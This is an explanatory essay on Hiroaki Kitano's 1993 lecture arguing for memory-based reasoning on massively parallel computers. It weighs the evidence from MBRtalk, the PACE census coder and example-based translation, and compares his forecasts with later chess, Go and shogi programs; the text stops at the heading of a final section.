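# Hiroaki Kitano's 1993 lecture "Challenges of Massive Parallelism" and its bet on data and computing power

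## What did Kitano argue in 1993?

In his 1993 lecture "Challenges of Massive Parallelism", the Japanese computer scientist Hiroaki Kitano argued that computers with thousands of processors change how people should build artificial intelligence. He proposed that researchers collect a very large number of worked examples instead of writing rules for a program to follow. The machine then answers a new case by finding the most similar stored cases and reusing their answers, a method called memory-based reasoning.

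Kitano gave the lecture as winner of the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) give to young researchers at their meetings. The 1993 meeting ran from August 28 to September 3 in Chambéry, France. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Thirteenth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1993) lists Kitano under both the electronics company NEC and Carnegie Mellon University, where Kitano had been a visiting researcher in machine translation since 1988. The choice of winner surprised people. Hendler (1994), in *Beyond the Fifth Generation*, attributed the surprise to ignorance, saying that many American researchers knew only Japan's Fifth Generation project, thought it a failure, and could not see how a leader in parallel AI had come out of Japan.

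The lecture was also an odd fit for the volume it appeared in, much of which covers roughly the kind of AI that Kitano wanted to move away from. More than a quarter of the pages are on knowledge representation, the study of how to write facts and rules in a formal language so that a program can reason with them. These pages include whole sessions on default logics and belief revision.

### The trouble with rules

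A rule-based system is a program whose knowledge is a set of if-then rules written by people. The main kind is the expert system, whose developers interview a specialist and turn the answers into rules, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis." The program then chains the rules together to reach a conclusion.

Cunningham, Smyth and Veale (1994) began their critique of the lecture, *On the Limitations of Memory Based Reasoning*, by describing its picture of "the traditional AI approach". On Kitano's account, that approach uses formal representations, rule-driven reasoning, a theory of the domain that the developers must already understand, and a hand-built knowledge base. It rests on the physical symbol system hypothesis, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's proposal that manipulating symbols is enough for general intelligence.

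Kitano complained that such programs worked only while they were small. Kitano's short paper for a Stanford symposium earlier that year, *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications*, contains the same diagram and three requirements that Cunningham and colleagues found in the lecture. In it, Kitano wrote that researchers usually build a highly intelligent program for a very restricted domain, a "toy system", and hope that more funding will scale it up. Experience with expert systems and machine translation suggested that this mostly would not work. One symptom was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of extracting expert knowledge, writing it as rules and maintaining those rules as they multiply.

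The work of maintaining rules is easy to underestimate. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other, while a set of 10,000 contains about 50 million. These figures are only an illustration, since most pairs never interact, but somebody has to find the ones that do. Kitano therefore called the bottleneck a software engineering problem, not a problem with the first principles of AI. This criticism is weaker than it first sounds, because it means that rules take too much labor, not that they cannot work. Anyone who thought the labor bearable could carry on, as Douglas Lenat did with Cyc, a project he started in 1984 in which people wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand on an enormous scale.

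Marvin Minsky (1991) had also made this diagnosis in *Logical vs. Analogical*, observing that a rule can look quite general inside a toy domain, but exceptions pile up as soon as the domain broadens. Unlike Kitano, who had a particular scheme in mind, Minsky concluded that there is no one best way to represent knowledge and wanted AI to stop concentrating on particular schemes.

### Useful first, intelligent later

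The lecture and the symposium paper share a diagram with two axes, the complexity of the task and the size of the domain, meaning how close it comes to the real world. A toy system does a complex task in a tiny domain, while an intelligent system does one in a large domain. Traditional AI tries to turn toy systems into intelligent ones by widening the domain, and gets stuck.

Kitano proposed the opposite approach, which was to build a simple program that covers a real domain at full size, put it to use, and then make it more intelligent step by step. His reasoning was partly financial, since a system that people can use early reduces the risk of the investment.

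Kitano acknowledged that the improvements might not come easily, in which case developers would have to write the more intelligent system from scratch and pay for development twice. Hardly anyone had seriously tried the approach, so nobody knew what other difficulties it held, but Kitano wrote, "At least it worth trying".

Cunningham and colleagues challenged this point. They accepted that memory-based systems did well on "entry level" tasks and that avoiding the labour of writing rules was a real advantage, but they doubted that such systems could handle harder tasks without a model of the domain. In one of their examples, one sentence says that Neville Marriner "played Mozart" in a concert tour, and another says that Tom Hulce "played Mozart" in a film. A translation program that cuts sentences into chunks and looks up each chunk separately gets the same chunk both times, although Marriner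 performed music and Hulce acted a part. To tell them apart, the program needs information that Hulce is an actor, or a way to relate the chunk to the word "film" later in the sentence.

Their other example comes from Déjà Vu, a program for designing the software that controls vehicles in a steel mill. A two-speed buggy and a two-speed lifting platform need control programs with the same structure (go fast, go slow, stop). But the buggy advances and the platform rises, so a search on surface features could easily miss that the solution for one also works for the other.

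These are good examples but not experiments, because Cunningham and colleagues ran no memory-based program on either problem. They also had a stake, since Déjà Vu used case-based reasoning, a related method that also stores past cases but adds a theory of the domain. Still, they doubted the same step that Kitano had admitted might fail.

### The machines

Fast conventional computers of the time already did several things at once by overlapping operations, as a car plant overlaps the stages of assembly. Hillis (1992), the designer of the Connection Machine, noted that some had dozens of operations under way at once. A massively parallel computer has thousands of simple processors working on a problem at the same time. According to Bell (1992), in *Ultracomputers*, the US military research agency DARPA was pursuing machines with more than 1,000 processing elements.

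The best-known example was the Connection Machine CM-2, made by Thinking Machines, which had up to 65,536 very simple processors that all carried out the same instruction at the same time. This suited memory-based reasoning because each processor could hold one stored case, and all of them could compare their cases with a new one simultaneously. A census classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe held 132,000 stored returns. A serial computer that checks them all needs 132,000 comparisons for each new return, while a full-size CM-2 needs three rounds of simultaneous comparisons, plus some steps to pick out the closest matches.

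Two other machines matter for Kitano's own work. He counted both as massively parallel, along with the Connection Machine, though only the Connection Machine would qualify by DARPA's count. Tetsuya Higuchi's group built IXM2 in Japan with only 64 main processors, but its memory chips could compare a query with every stored word at once, about 256,000 words across the machine. Dan Moldovan designed SNAP, the Semantic Network Array Processor, to work through networks of linked concepts, and its prototype had 144 processors. Kitano ran example-based machine translation, which translates a phrase by adapting the stored translation of the most similar phrase, on both the CM-2 and IXM2.

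Cunningham and colleagues pointed to a result that was evidence against the idea that this hardware favoured examples over rules. Matthew Evett and colleagues, including Hendler, had put a large hand-built knowledge base on parallel hardware and searched it for entries that fitted a given description. If the network is *d* levels deep and each entry branches into *B* others on average, a serial machine needs on the order of *B*<sup>*d*</sup> steps in the worst case, while the parallel one needs on the order of *d*. For *B* = 10 and *d* = 5, that is 100,000 steps against 5.

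Parallel machines could also speed up symbolic reasoning enormously, but they could not write the knowledge base. I think Kitano's case against rules rests on the human labour they require, and the hardware matters because it makes the less laborious alternative practical.

### Computing, data and modeling

Put together from the lecture and the symposium paper, the argument runs like this:

1. Systems of hand-written rules do not scale, because people cannot write and maintain enough rules.
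2. The quality of an AI system rises with computing power, with the amount of stored data, and with modeling, meaning how well the system's design represents the task.
3. None of the three is enough without the others.
4. Massively parallel machines supply the computing power, and make very large stores of examples usable.
5. Researchers should therefore build AI on large memories of examples, run it on such machines, and take care over the modeling.

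Kitano's example for computing power was Deep Thought, the chess machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon. Kitano wrote that the strength of chess machines had followed their computing power almost directly. People had once expected a grandmaster program to need strong heuristics, that is, a lot of chess knowledge.

To show the importance of data, Kitano pointed to a series of memory-based programs. The series began in 1986 with MBRtalk, Craig Stanfill and David Waltz's system for pronouncing English words. Later programs dealt with translation, protein structure and census forms, where a memory-based classifier beat an expert system. His example for modeling was SPHINX, Kai-Fu Lee's speech recogniser. Lee got much of its accuracy from better statistical models of speech, for instance by modeling a sound differently depending on the sounds around it. Kitano warned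 that with poor modeling, even a massively parallel machine and a great deal of data would give poor results.

The symposium paper has a curve for each factor: a chess program's score against search depth, accuracy against the size of the memory, and accuracy against the sophistication of the model. The curves are sketches with no numbers on their labeled axes, and Kitano introduced the memory curve as a "general relationship". The chess and speech curves may well be based on real results, but nobody could work out from them how much accuracy a given amount of data adds, or where the gains level off.

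The chess curve also makes computing power look a little more effective than it is, because its axis is search depth. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking *d* moves ahead means examining about 35^*d* positions. Alpha-beta pruning, the standard method for skipping lines of play that cannot affect the result, at best reduces that number to its square root. In that best case, each extra move of depth still requires about six times as much computing. A straight line on Kitano's axis would therefore mean a steady gain for every sixfold increase in computing power, which is much harder to sustain than a steady gain for every added processor.

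Modeling is the weak point of the argument. "Sophistication" has no unit, so a defender could blame any failure on the wrong model. In the simple systems of the time, modeling meant things like working out which words in a census reply best predict the right category. Cunningham and colleagues had the sharper worry that, for complex tasks, modeling would become as laborious as the knowledge engineering that memory-based reasoning was supposed to avoid.

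### Was it only about memory?

"Examples instead of rules" fairly summarizes the method Kitano championed, but his argument was broader. Of his three pieces of evidence, only the one about data involves memory-based reasoning. Deep Thought searched ahead through possible moves. SPHINX used a statistical model whose numerical settings came from training on recordings, which is neither a set of hand-written rules nor a store of cases.

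Memory-based reasoning gets most of the attention in the symposium paper. It is Kitano's main proposal for speech translation and part of his proposal for game-playing and for searching large stores of information. The paper gives two sentences to neural networks, programs whose behaviour is set by numerical weights adjusted during training, as one option for special hardware. It mentions genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, only in passing, as a use for associative memory chips. For the hardest problems, Kitano proposed combining memory with other methods. His plan for the board games shogi and Go also used search and machine learning.

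Kitano's other work was broader. Sony CSL's list of Kitano's writings, *Publications*, includes papers from 1990 on designing neural networks with genetic algorithms. It also includes "The Challenge of Massive Parallelism", a chapter in *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence*, the book that Kitano and Hendler edited in 1994. The bookseller Schweitzer Online describes that book as covering neural networks, genetic algorithms and artificial life as well as memory-based reasoning. So Kitano backed massively parallel hardware for many uses, and saw memory-based reasoning as the most promising of them for language.

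Much of the case was also older than the lecture. Waltz, who worked at Thinking Machines, had been making it since the 1980s. His 1987 position paper *Connectionist Models* listed abilities that are hard to achieve with traditional logic-based models, including finding the nearest match instead of an exact one, learning, and growing by many orders of magnitude. The paper was about connectionist models, the family that includes neural networks, which shows how close the two approaches then seemed.

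Waltz also supplied what may be the most direct evidence on the cost of labour. Waltz's *Commercial Applications of Massively Parallel Supercomputers for the 90's* describes a classifier that compared new items with stored ones on a massively parallel machine and took 98% less time to develop than an expert system. This is a vendor's figure, since Thinking Machines sold the computers, but even a much smaller saving would have supported the point about the labour of writing rules.

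In 1990 Waltz gave a paper titled "Massively Parallel AI", and in 1991 he joined Kitano, Hendler, Higuchi and Moldovan on a panel on the subject at IJCAI in Sydney. Kitano cited both in the opening sentence of the symposium paper. The panelists included a specialist in parallel knowledge bases, the co-inventor of memory-based reasoning, and the people behind IXM2 and SNAP. They did not all want to use the machines for the same purpose.

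## How does memory-based reasoning work, and what had it shown by 1993?

Memory-based reasoning is a version of nearest-neighbour classification, which statisticians had studied since the 1950s. In 1986 Stanfill and Waltz added a way to measure the similarity of non-numerical data, such as letters and words, and ran the method on a Connection Machine.

They tried the method on English pronunciation. Daelemans and van den Bosch (2001), in *TreeTalk*, use the made-up word "veat" to explain why examples suit this task. A reader who has never seen it will rhyme it with "heat" and "seat", because words with similar spellings usually sound alike. Exceptions need no special treatment, since a program that has stored "great" will not rhyme it with "heat".

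### From "city" to "cell"

Stanfill and Waltz's program, MBRtalk, kept one record for every letter of every word in its dictionary. A record held the letter, the four letters on each side of it, its sound and its stress. For a new word, the program made the same kind of record for each letter but left the sound and stress blank. It compared each new record with all the stored ones and filled in the blanks from the nearest.

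The simplest way to compare two records is to count the positions where their letters differ. This works badly for pronunciation. The letter in the middle matters much more than a letter four places away, and some mismatches matter more than others ("f" is closer in sound to "v" than to "a"). Stanfill and Waltz corrected for both problems with frequencies from the database. Take all the stored records that have the letter *x* in a certain position, and let P(*s*|*x*) be the share of them with the sound *s*. The distance between a new record X and a stored record Y is then a sum over the positions *i*:

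D(X, Y) = Σ<sub>i</sub> w(x<sub>i</sub>) · δ(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

δ(x, y) = Σ<sub>s</sub> [P(s|x) − P(s|y)]²

w(x) = √( Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s|x)² )

The difference δ is small when two letters tend to go with the same sounds. The weight w is large when the letter in the new record is a good clue to the sound. A letter that always goes with one sound has a weight of 1, while a letter that goes with ten sounds equally often has a weight of about 0.32.

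As an example with invented counts, suppose the program has to pronounce the "c" in "cell", and its memory holds ten words with "ce", ten with "ci" and ten with "ca". The "c" sounds like /s/ in nine of the "ce" words, eight of the "ci" words and none of the "ca" words, and like /k/ in the rest.

| Letter after "c" | Share with /s/ | Share with /k/ | Squared difference from "e" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
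| e | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| i | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 |

The weight for "e" is √(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.91. If we ignore the other letters, "cell" is about 0.02 away from "city" and 1.47 away from "cat", so the program retrieves "city" and pronounces the "c" as /s/, without anyone having to write a rule that "c" is soft before "e" and "i". A plain count of mismatches would have produced a tie, because "i" and "a" both differ from "e".

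Once the machine has the frequencies, it can compute the distance from the new record to each stored record separately, so the method suits a machine with one processor per record. A control computer broadcasts the new record one field at a time, and every processor updates the score of its own record. The processors need to compare scores only at the end, to find the best one. A large pronunciation dictionary needs more than one record per processor. The English dictionary that Daelemans and van den Bosch later used had 77,565 words, which made 675,745 records, or about ten for each processor of the largest CM-2.

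The obvious rival was NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained on the same task. According to Daelemans and van den Bosch, who built memory-based systems themselves, Stanfill and Waltz reported better accuracy than NETtalk on the same data, and two other researchers found the same with similar methods in 1990 and 1991. The 1991 program used a simpler distance measure, with hand-set weights that gave less importance to letters farther from the middle one, so Stanfill and Waltz's formula was apparently not essential to the result.

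### The census test

Kitano's best evidence against hand-written rules came from the US Census Bureau. The 1990 census asked people to describe their industry and occupation in their own words. Sorting the roughly 22 million responses into 232 industry and 504 occupation categories by hand would have cost about $15 million. The Bureau had spent eight years developing an expert system, AIOCS, that worked from the phrases in the clerks' coding manuals. It used AIOCS for the census and left the difficult responses to more than 500 clerks.

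*Trading MIPS and Memory for Knowledge Engineering* (Creecy and Masand, 1992) compared AIOCS with PACE, a memory-based program that matched each new return against 132,247 coded returns from the 1980 census.

| | PACE | AIOCS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry: returns coded as accurately as by clerks | 63% | 57% |
| Occupation: returns coded as accurately as by clerks | 57% | 37% |
| Development time | 4 person-months | 192 person-months |

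In the symposium paper, Kitano gave PACE's industry figure as 83%. The other three percentages agree with Creecy and Masand's, so 83% is most likely a misprint for 63%. The higher figure increases PACE's lead from 6 percentage points to 26.

Kitano also called the figures "classification accuracy", but they measure coverage, the share of returns that a program can code without help. PACE gave each answer a confidence score, which was lower when the second-best category scored nearly as well as the best, and passed low-scoring returns to a clerk. Creecy and Masand set the cut-offs so that the answers PACE kept were at least as accurate as a clerk's, which meant 90% correct for industry and 86% for occupation. A coverage of 63% means PACE could do 63% of the industry coding without making more mistakes than clerks did. They estimated that PACE would have cut the clerks' work over both tasks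 by 60%, compared with 47% for AIOCS.

The difference in labour was much larger than the difference in coverage. It matches the 98% saving in development time that Waltz advertised, so the two figures are probably one piece of evidence. Waltz co-wrote the census paper. He and Masand worked at Thinking Machines, but Creecy worked at the Census Bureau. They also described the kind of maintenance trouble that Kitano complained about. When experts added phrases and rules to AIOCS, they were often surprised to find that coverage and accuracy barely improved, or got worse.

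The four person-months do not include the cost of the examples. Clerks had coded the 1980 returns three times, and experts had reviewed the results. At about 70 cents a return, the average price implied by the $15 million estimate, the clerks' work alone would have cost around $270,000. Creecy and Masand left this out of both totals because AIOCS needed the same returns for testing. That is fair for the census, but a project that starts without labelled examples has to pay for them.

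#### How much modeling did PACE need?

PACE had no theory of the labour market, but its developers still had to decide what to compare. They treated each word as a clue and recorded which question it answered, since "attorney" under occupation usually means a lawyer, while under industry it often means a clerk or secretary in a lawyer's office. They did not reduce words to their stems, because "attorneys" indicated legal services 98% of the time and "attorney" only 68%, and merging the two would have lost that difference.

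Pairs of words could be much better clues than single words. A return with "shop" as an industry word had a 24% chance of belonging to general machinery, and one with "machinist" as an occupation word had a 29% chance. A return with both had a 93% chance. About 65,000 returns produced more than 4.5 million such clues, and a CM-2 with 32,000 processors could work out all their weights in under ten minutes.

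Creecy and Masand then tried different ways of combining the clues. For industry, the best method used pairs of words and treated each clue as a separate chance of being right, so one very strong clue could decide the answer, but several weaker ones could still add up. For occupation, the best method used single words and a vote among the 12 nearest returns. They found these methods by running the alternatives, which would have been impractical on a slower machine. This is some evidence against Cunningham and colleagues' worry that modeling would become as laborious as writing rules, at least for a task this simple.

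#### How much did more data help?

Kitano's sketch of accuracy against memory size had no numbers, but Creecy and Masand had measured such a curve. They ran a simplified industry coder on random subsets of the database and made it assign a code to every return. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points between a tenth of the database and all of it, or 3 to 4 points per doubling. They expected accuracy to reach 75% with 264,000 examples.

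Each doubling of the data also doubles the number of comparisons. If accuracy had kept rising at the same rate, this simplified coder would have needed about five million examples to reach 90% across all returns, and nobody knew whether that rate would hold. More data did help, as Kitano argued, but each extra percentage point took more additional examples than the last.

#### What did PACE's win prove?

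Both programs processed the same kind of returns, and Creecy and Masand tested PACE only on returns they had kept out of its memory, so the comparison is better than most. But the programs differed in several ways. AIOCS took its vocabulary from coding manuals, while PACE took its from what people had written. AIOCS also used numerical weights, so it was not a pure set of rules. The result supports learning from real responses over building a program from manuals and expert advice.

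PACE is weaker evidence for keeping every example in memory. One version calculated in advance how strongly each clue pointed to each category, then chose the category with the strongest clue. This version could discard the original returns, and it did about as well as a basic version that kept them. The best occupation coder, however, needed the stored returns because it took a vote among neighbours.

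*Towards a Better Understanding of Memory-Based Reasoning Systems* (1994) made a more informative comparison, between two programs that both learn from data. It tested PEBLS, which keeps individual cases, against a Bayesian classifier, which reduces the data to probabilities. PEBLS did comparatively well on a wide range of real and artificial tasks. On the census data, Creecy's earlier Bayesian classifier did worse than AIOCS, even though it learned from the same 1980 returns. The classifier ran on a serial computer that could not handle pairs of words. The examples alone were not enough, which fits Kitano's claim that data, computing power and modeling are all necessary.

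### Translating by example

The Japanese phrase "A no B" joins two nouns, and its English translation depends on what they mean. "Kyōto no kaigi" is "a conference in Kyoto", but "mittsu no hoteru" is "three hotels". Suppose a program has stored both examples and has to translate "Tōkyō no hoteru". The new phrase shares the word for hotel with the second example, but Tokyo is a city like Kyoto, so the first is the better example to follow and gives "a hotel in Tokyo". To choose it, the program has to give the first noun more weight in this case and treat Tokyo as similar to Kyoto.

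Kitano reported that an example-based system from ATR, a Japanese laboratory working on telephone interpreting, translated such phrases with 89% accuracy, against about 40-50% for traditional systems. A later ATR system translated dialogue with 88.9% accuracy. Kitano did not name the traditional systems or give the number of test phrases. A general-purpose translator might also do badly against a program that specialises in one construction.

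The ATR system also relied on hand-built knowledge. Its developers, Eiichiro Sumita and Hitoshi Iida, measured the distance between nouns with a thesaurus in which lexicographers had arranged words by meaning. This allowed the program to treat Tokyo as similar to Kyoto. Sumita and Iida replaced rules about the phrase with examples but kept a general model of what words mean.

Kitano's own work was mostly about speed. *Toward High Performance Machine Translation* (Kitano, Moldovan and Cha, 1991) described a version of ΦDMDIALOG, Kitano's speech translation system, for the SNAP machine. This version parsed a sentence in milliseconds, while most translation systems took between a few seconds and a few minutes to translate one. Kitano and Higuchi's parser on IXM2 also worked in milliseconds.

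The SNAP program searched a network of words, concepts and sentence patterns by sending markers along the links:

1. Each incoming word activates its node, and a marker travels up from there to more general concepts.
2. Another marker waits at whatever part of a pattern should come next.
3. When the two meet, the waiting marker moves on to the next part. If there are no parts left, the program accepts the whole pattern.
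4. If several readings survive to the end of the sentence, the program keeps the one with the lowest cost.

Many readings can advance at the same time, so the hardware suits the work. But Kitano and colleagues compiled this network from grammar rules they had written for the system, and they said its patterns "roughly" corresponded to the phrase structure rules of a conventional grammar. The timings therefore show that parallel machines could parse very quickly, but not that examples could replace a grammar.

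### What happens with a new sentence?

A machine can store a large number of sentences with their translations and recognise any of them very quickly. But in *Speech-to-speech translation* (1995), a review of Kitano's book on the system, Nigel Ward of the University of Tokyo called such a system "not very useful" if it could translate only the sentences already in its memory.

Ward found three answers in the book. The first was that no sentence is infinitely long, so the number of possible sentences is finite and a big enough memory can hold them all. This is true but useless in practice, because a ten-word sentence with only ten choices for each word would already have ten billion versions. The other answers were to store abstract patterns alongside the sentences, and to combine stored cases with grammatical constraints. Ward found no explanation of how either handled a new sentence, and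 judged that even all three answers together did not seem to be enough. Ward also saw no sign that the finished program could translate a new sentence. Apart from timings, the only specific result was that one version had "covered" at least 300 sentences from a set of conference-registration dialogues.

Ward also objected to Kitano's claim that nobody had previously studied memory-based processing in machine translation. Hideto Tomabechi had published on it in 1987, and Ward thought the book drew very heavily on a 1989 report by Tomabechi and others, including Kitano.

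The best reply is that some of the patterns in the SNAP paper are abstract, so a new sentence can still fit one. But those patterns came from grammar rules, so they also give the other side considerable support. ATR's results are better evidence that examples can carry over to new phrases, though only for fairly narrow tasks. Ward's criticism of the book seems right. It is also awkward for the award, which Kitano won for this work, according to the book's back cover.

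### Could the method do without a model of the world?

Cunningham and colleagues at Trinity College Dublin thought it could not, except on simple tasks. PACE suggests an answer to their "played Mozart" example. A program can treat "played" and "film" as a pair, just as PACE paired "shop" with "machinist", and learn from examples that the pair points to acting, without knowing that Tom Hulce is an actor. But the words in a useful pair can be far apart, and the pair itself can be rare. The census data contained more than 50,000 different words, which could form over a billion pairs, and most of those would never appear in the examples.

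Cunningham and colleagues described a harder problem in their steel mill example. After finding a similar case, a system often has to change the old solution to fit the new problem. Suppose it retrieves the control program for a two-speed buggy, which slows down 200 millimetres before its destination and then stops, but the new buggy has only one speed. The system has to replace "buggy 1" with "buggy 2" and also remove the fast stage and the check that triggers the slowdown. To do this, it needs some information about what those steps are for.

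Developers could also store a one-speed example, but they would then have to anticipate every combination of vehicle, speed, load and route. Classification avoids this problem because a program can reuse a category code unchanged. PACE's success is therefore little evidence that memory-based reasoning works for design or planning, and Cunningham and colleagues have the stronger argument for the programs of the time.

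### Who should be in charge, logic or memory?

Researchers in Japan's Fifth Generation project, the government's programme to build parallel computers for logical reasoning, accepted that massive parallelism was useful for matching and searching. But in *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications* (1993), Nitta and Wong wanted logical inference to keep control of the whole process.

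Nitta and Wong's example was HELIC-II, a program for legal reasoning. One part applied statutes as rules. The other compared the facts with old court cases, because the terms in a statute are often too vague to apply directly. With only 50 old cases, this comparison already took about 70% of the computing time. The second stage of the comparison, which matched the arguments in the old cases to the new facts, ran more than 50 times faster on 64 processors than on one. They wanted to speed up the matching further and keep the rules for tasks such as explaining a conclusion or debating it with the user.

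A supporter of memory-based reasoning could reply that stored cases are explanations too. Creecy and Masand argued that the nearest examples serve as precedents, which people find natural and believable. PACE also worked without logical inference directing it. But a court, unlike a census coder, must follow statutes, so it has to check whether the law makes an exception even when it finds a similar case.

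Kitano was open to combining methods, so the disagreement was partly about which should come first. *Improving Accuracy by Combining Rule-based and Case-based Reasoning* (Golding and Rosenbloom, 1995) tested one combination on pronouncing names. The program used rough rules for a first answer, then looked for stored exceptions similar enough to override it. It was more accurate than the rules or the cases alone.

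## Which of Kitano's forecasts came true?

Kitano put a date on only one of his forecasts. In the symposium paper, he wrote that a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, designed for memory-based reasoning, would be feasible within five years. Nobody seems to have built one. His other forecasts are mostly goals, and by 2026 researchers and companies had reached most of them at least in part, but seldom by looking up stored cases.

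Kitano called the goals "grand challenges", a term from the US High Performance Computing Act of 1991 for problems of wide economic and scientific impact whose solution needs high-performance computing. His list came partly from two workshops in 1992, one sponsored by the US National Science Foundation in February and one he organised in Tokyo in October. He also noted that work on the human genome, speech translation and some robots had already started, so those entries are weak evidence of his foresight.

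| Target in 1993 | Outcome by 2026 | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess machine that beats "the grand master" | Reached in 1997 | Parallel search, mostly hand-made chess knowledge |
| Go program that beats the top players | Reached in 2016 | Neural networks, human games, self-play, search |
| Shogi program that beats the Meijin, Japan's champion | Reached in 2017 | Search, with an evaluation learned from games |
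| Speech-to-speech translation | Reached for everyday conversation | Neural networks |
| Human genome analysis | Full sequence by 2023, interpretation unfinished | Sequencing machines, statistics, neural networks |
| Intelligent vehicles | Driverless taxis in some cities | Sensors, maps, neural networks |
| Robots and programs for daily tasks | Programs far ahead of robots | Neural networks |
| GAIA, intelligent access to all information | Largely reached | Web search and language models |
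| Wafer holding 2 million stored cases | Apparently never built | None |

### Chess

Kitano expected Deep Thought II, a machine with 1,000 processors that would examine over a billion moves a second, to "beat the grand master". He probably meant the world champion, since he also used "Grand Master" to translate "Meijin". *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) dates Deep Thought's first tournament win over a grandmaster to 1988, five years before the lecture.

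IBM's Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5-2.5 in May 1997. It had 480 chess chips, about half the number Kitano had mentioned, and 30 general-purpose processors. It averaged 126 million positions a second, about an eighth of the speed he had mentioned.

The result fits Kitano's view of computing power quite well. Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Thought in 1989, and Hsu and Campbell thought he might effectively have been 550 rating points stronger. They calculated that searching three moves deeper (counting each player's move separately) would make up the difference, if each extra move kept adding as much strength. With alpha-beta pruning at its best, three more moves take about 200 times as much searching. Deep Thought examined 700,000 positions a second, so its successor would have needed to examine about 145 million, close to Deep Blue's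 actual speed.

But Deep Blue also had a lot of chess knowledge. An earlier version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov 4-2 in 1996. The team more than doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but they thought the search was already good enough. They spent most of their time on the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, and made most of the features and their weights by hand. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if the pawn might soon leave the file by capturing something. Campbell and colleagues considered this feature critical in the second game of the rematch.

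This is the kind of labour Kitano hoped to avoid. Since the team improved the hardware and the evaluation together, we can't tell from the match how much each contributed. Campbell and colleagues also estimated that the full machine ran at about 8 to 12% efficiency, so its 480 chips did roughly the useful work of 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones.

Memory played a smaller part. Deep Blue used a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus, worth up to half a pawn, to moves that strong players had favoured. In the second game of the rematch, its first nine moves came from an opening book that grandmasters had prepared, and the next eight came from this summary. This is close to memory-based reasoning, but it worked only when the same position had occurred before. Once Kasparov played something new, the machine had to rely on its search.

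### Go with and without human games

Kitano doubted that computing power alone would solve Go. He put the number of possible games at about 10<sup>300</sup>, compared with 10<sup>120</sup> for chess. Masters of Go and shogi memorise major past matches, and he thought they very probably reasoned from those memories. He therefore wanted a machine to store these matches too, and to combine them with search, good modeling and machine learning.

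AlphaGo, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2016, had all these ingredients in some form. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from an online Go server. For a position *s*, the network gave each possible move a probability. Training adjusted the network's weights σ to make the move *a* that the human player had chosen more probable:

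Δσ ∝ ∂ log p<sub>σ</sub>(a|s) / ∂σ

The expression on the right is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. AlphaGo kept only the weights, whereas a memory-based program would have kept the 30 million positions and looked for the one most like the current board. AlphaGo improved the weights by playing against itself, trained a second network to estimate who was winning, and used both networks to guide a search.

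According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5-0 and then Lee Sedol 4-1. Lee was Korean and not the Japanese Meijin, but he was one of the best players in the world, so AlphaGo can reasonably be counted as having met the target.

Kitano had also suggested testing how well a machine could play from stored games alone. The closest result comes from AlphaGo, which won 85% of its games against Pachi, an established Go program, without searching ahead. But its network had also trained by playing against itself, so the result does not show how well it would have played from human games alone.

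A year later, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero without using human games. The program started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that it beat the original AlphaGo 100-0 after three days of training. DeepMind (2017) said the method was more powerful because the limits of human knowledge no longer constrained it.

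The score overstates the effect of dropping the human games, because DeepMind also merged the two networks into one and removed the hand-made input features used in earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero's only input was the stones on the board. Still, a program trained without any master games was better than one trained on millions of human positions, so Kitano was wrong to think that a Go machine needed a store of master games.

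AlphaGo Zero learned from a great deal of data, but it produced that data itself by using computing power. Kitano meant data that people had collected, so AlphaGo Zero doesn't support his forecast about data.

David Silver, who led the project, took the result as evidence for something like Kitano's third factor, modeling. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* quotes him as saying that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume when they credit big data and massive computation. His remark is more convincing about collected data than about computation, because the program had to search ahead at every move of its training games.

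DeepMind then applied the method to chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives the search speeds:

| Game | AlphaZero, positions per second | Conventional rival, positions per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 80,000 | 70 million (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 40,000 | 35 million (Elmo) |

AlphaZero was stronger than both rivals although it examined only 1/875 as many positions. It may not have used less computing, because evaluating a position with a neural network takes far more computing than a conventional evaluation. But Kitano's chess curve used search depth to represent computing power, and AlphaZero used its computing mainly to judge each position better.

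### Shogi

Shogi players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the possibilities do not narrow towards the end as they do in chess. Kitano estimated 10<sup>200</sup> possible shogi games. *Learning to Play* (2026) instead gives the number of possible positions, which is 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi and 10<sup>47</sup> for chess.

In April and May 2017 the program Ponanza won both games of a match against Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin, which met the target Kitano had set. Ponanza searched ahead much as chess programs do. Its developers had the program learn the weights of its evaluation function from the records of professional games, and later from its own games, instead of setting them all by hand.

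Ponanza best matches Kitano's approach, because computing, master games, modeling and learning all contributed. But it used the old games for training and did not choose moves by looking up the most similar game. Later in 2017, AlphaZero's results also showed that strong shogi programs, like strong Go programs, did not need human games.

### The other challenges

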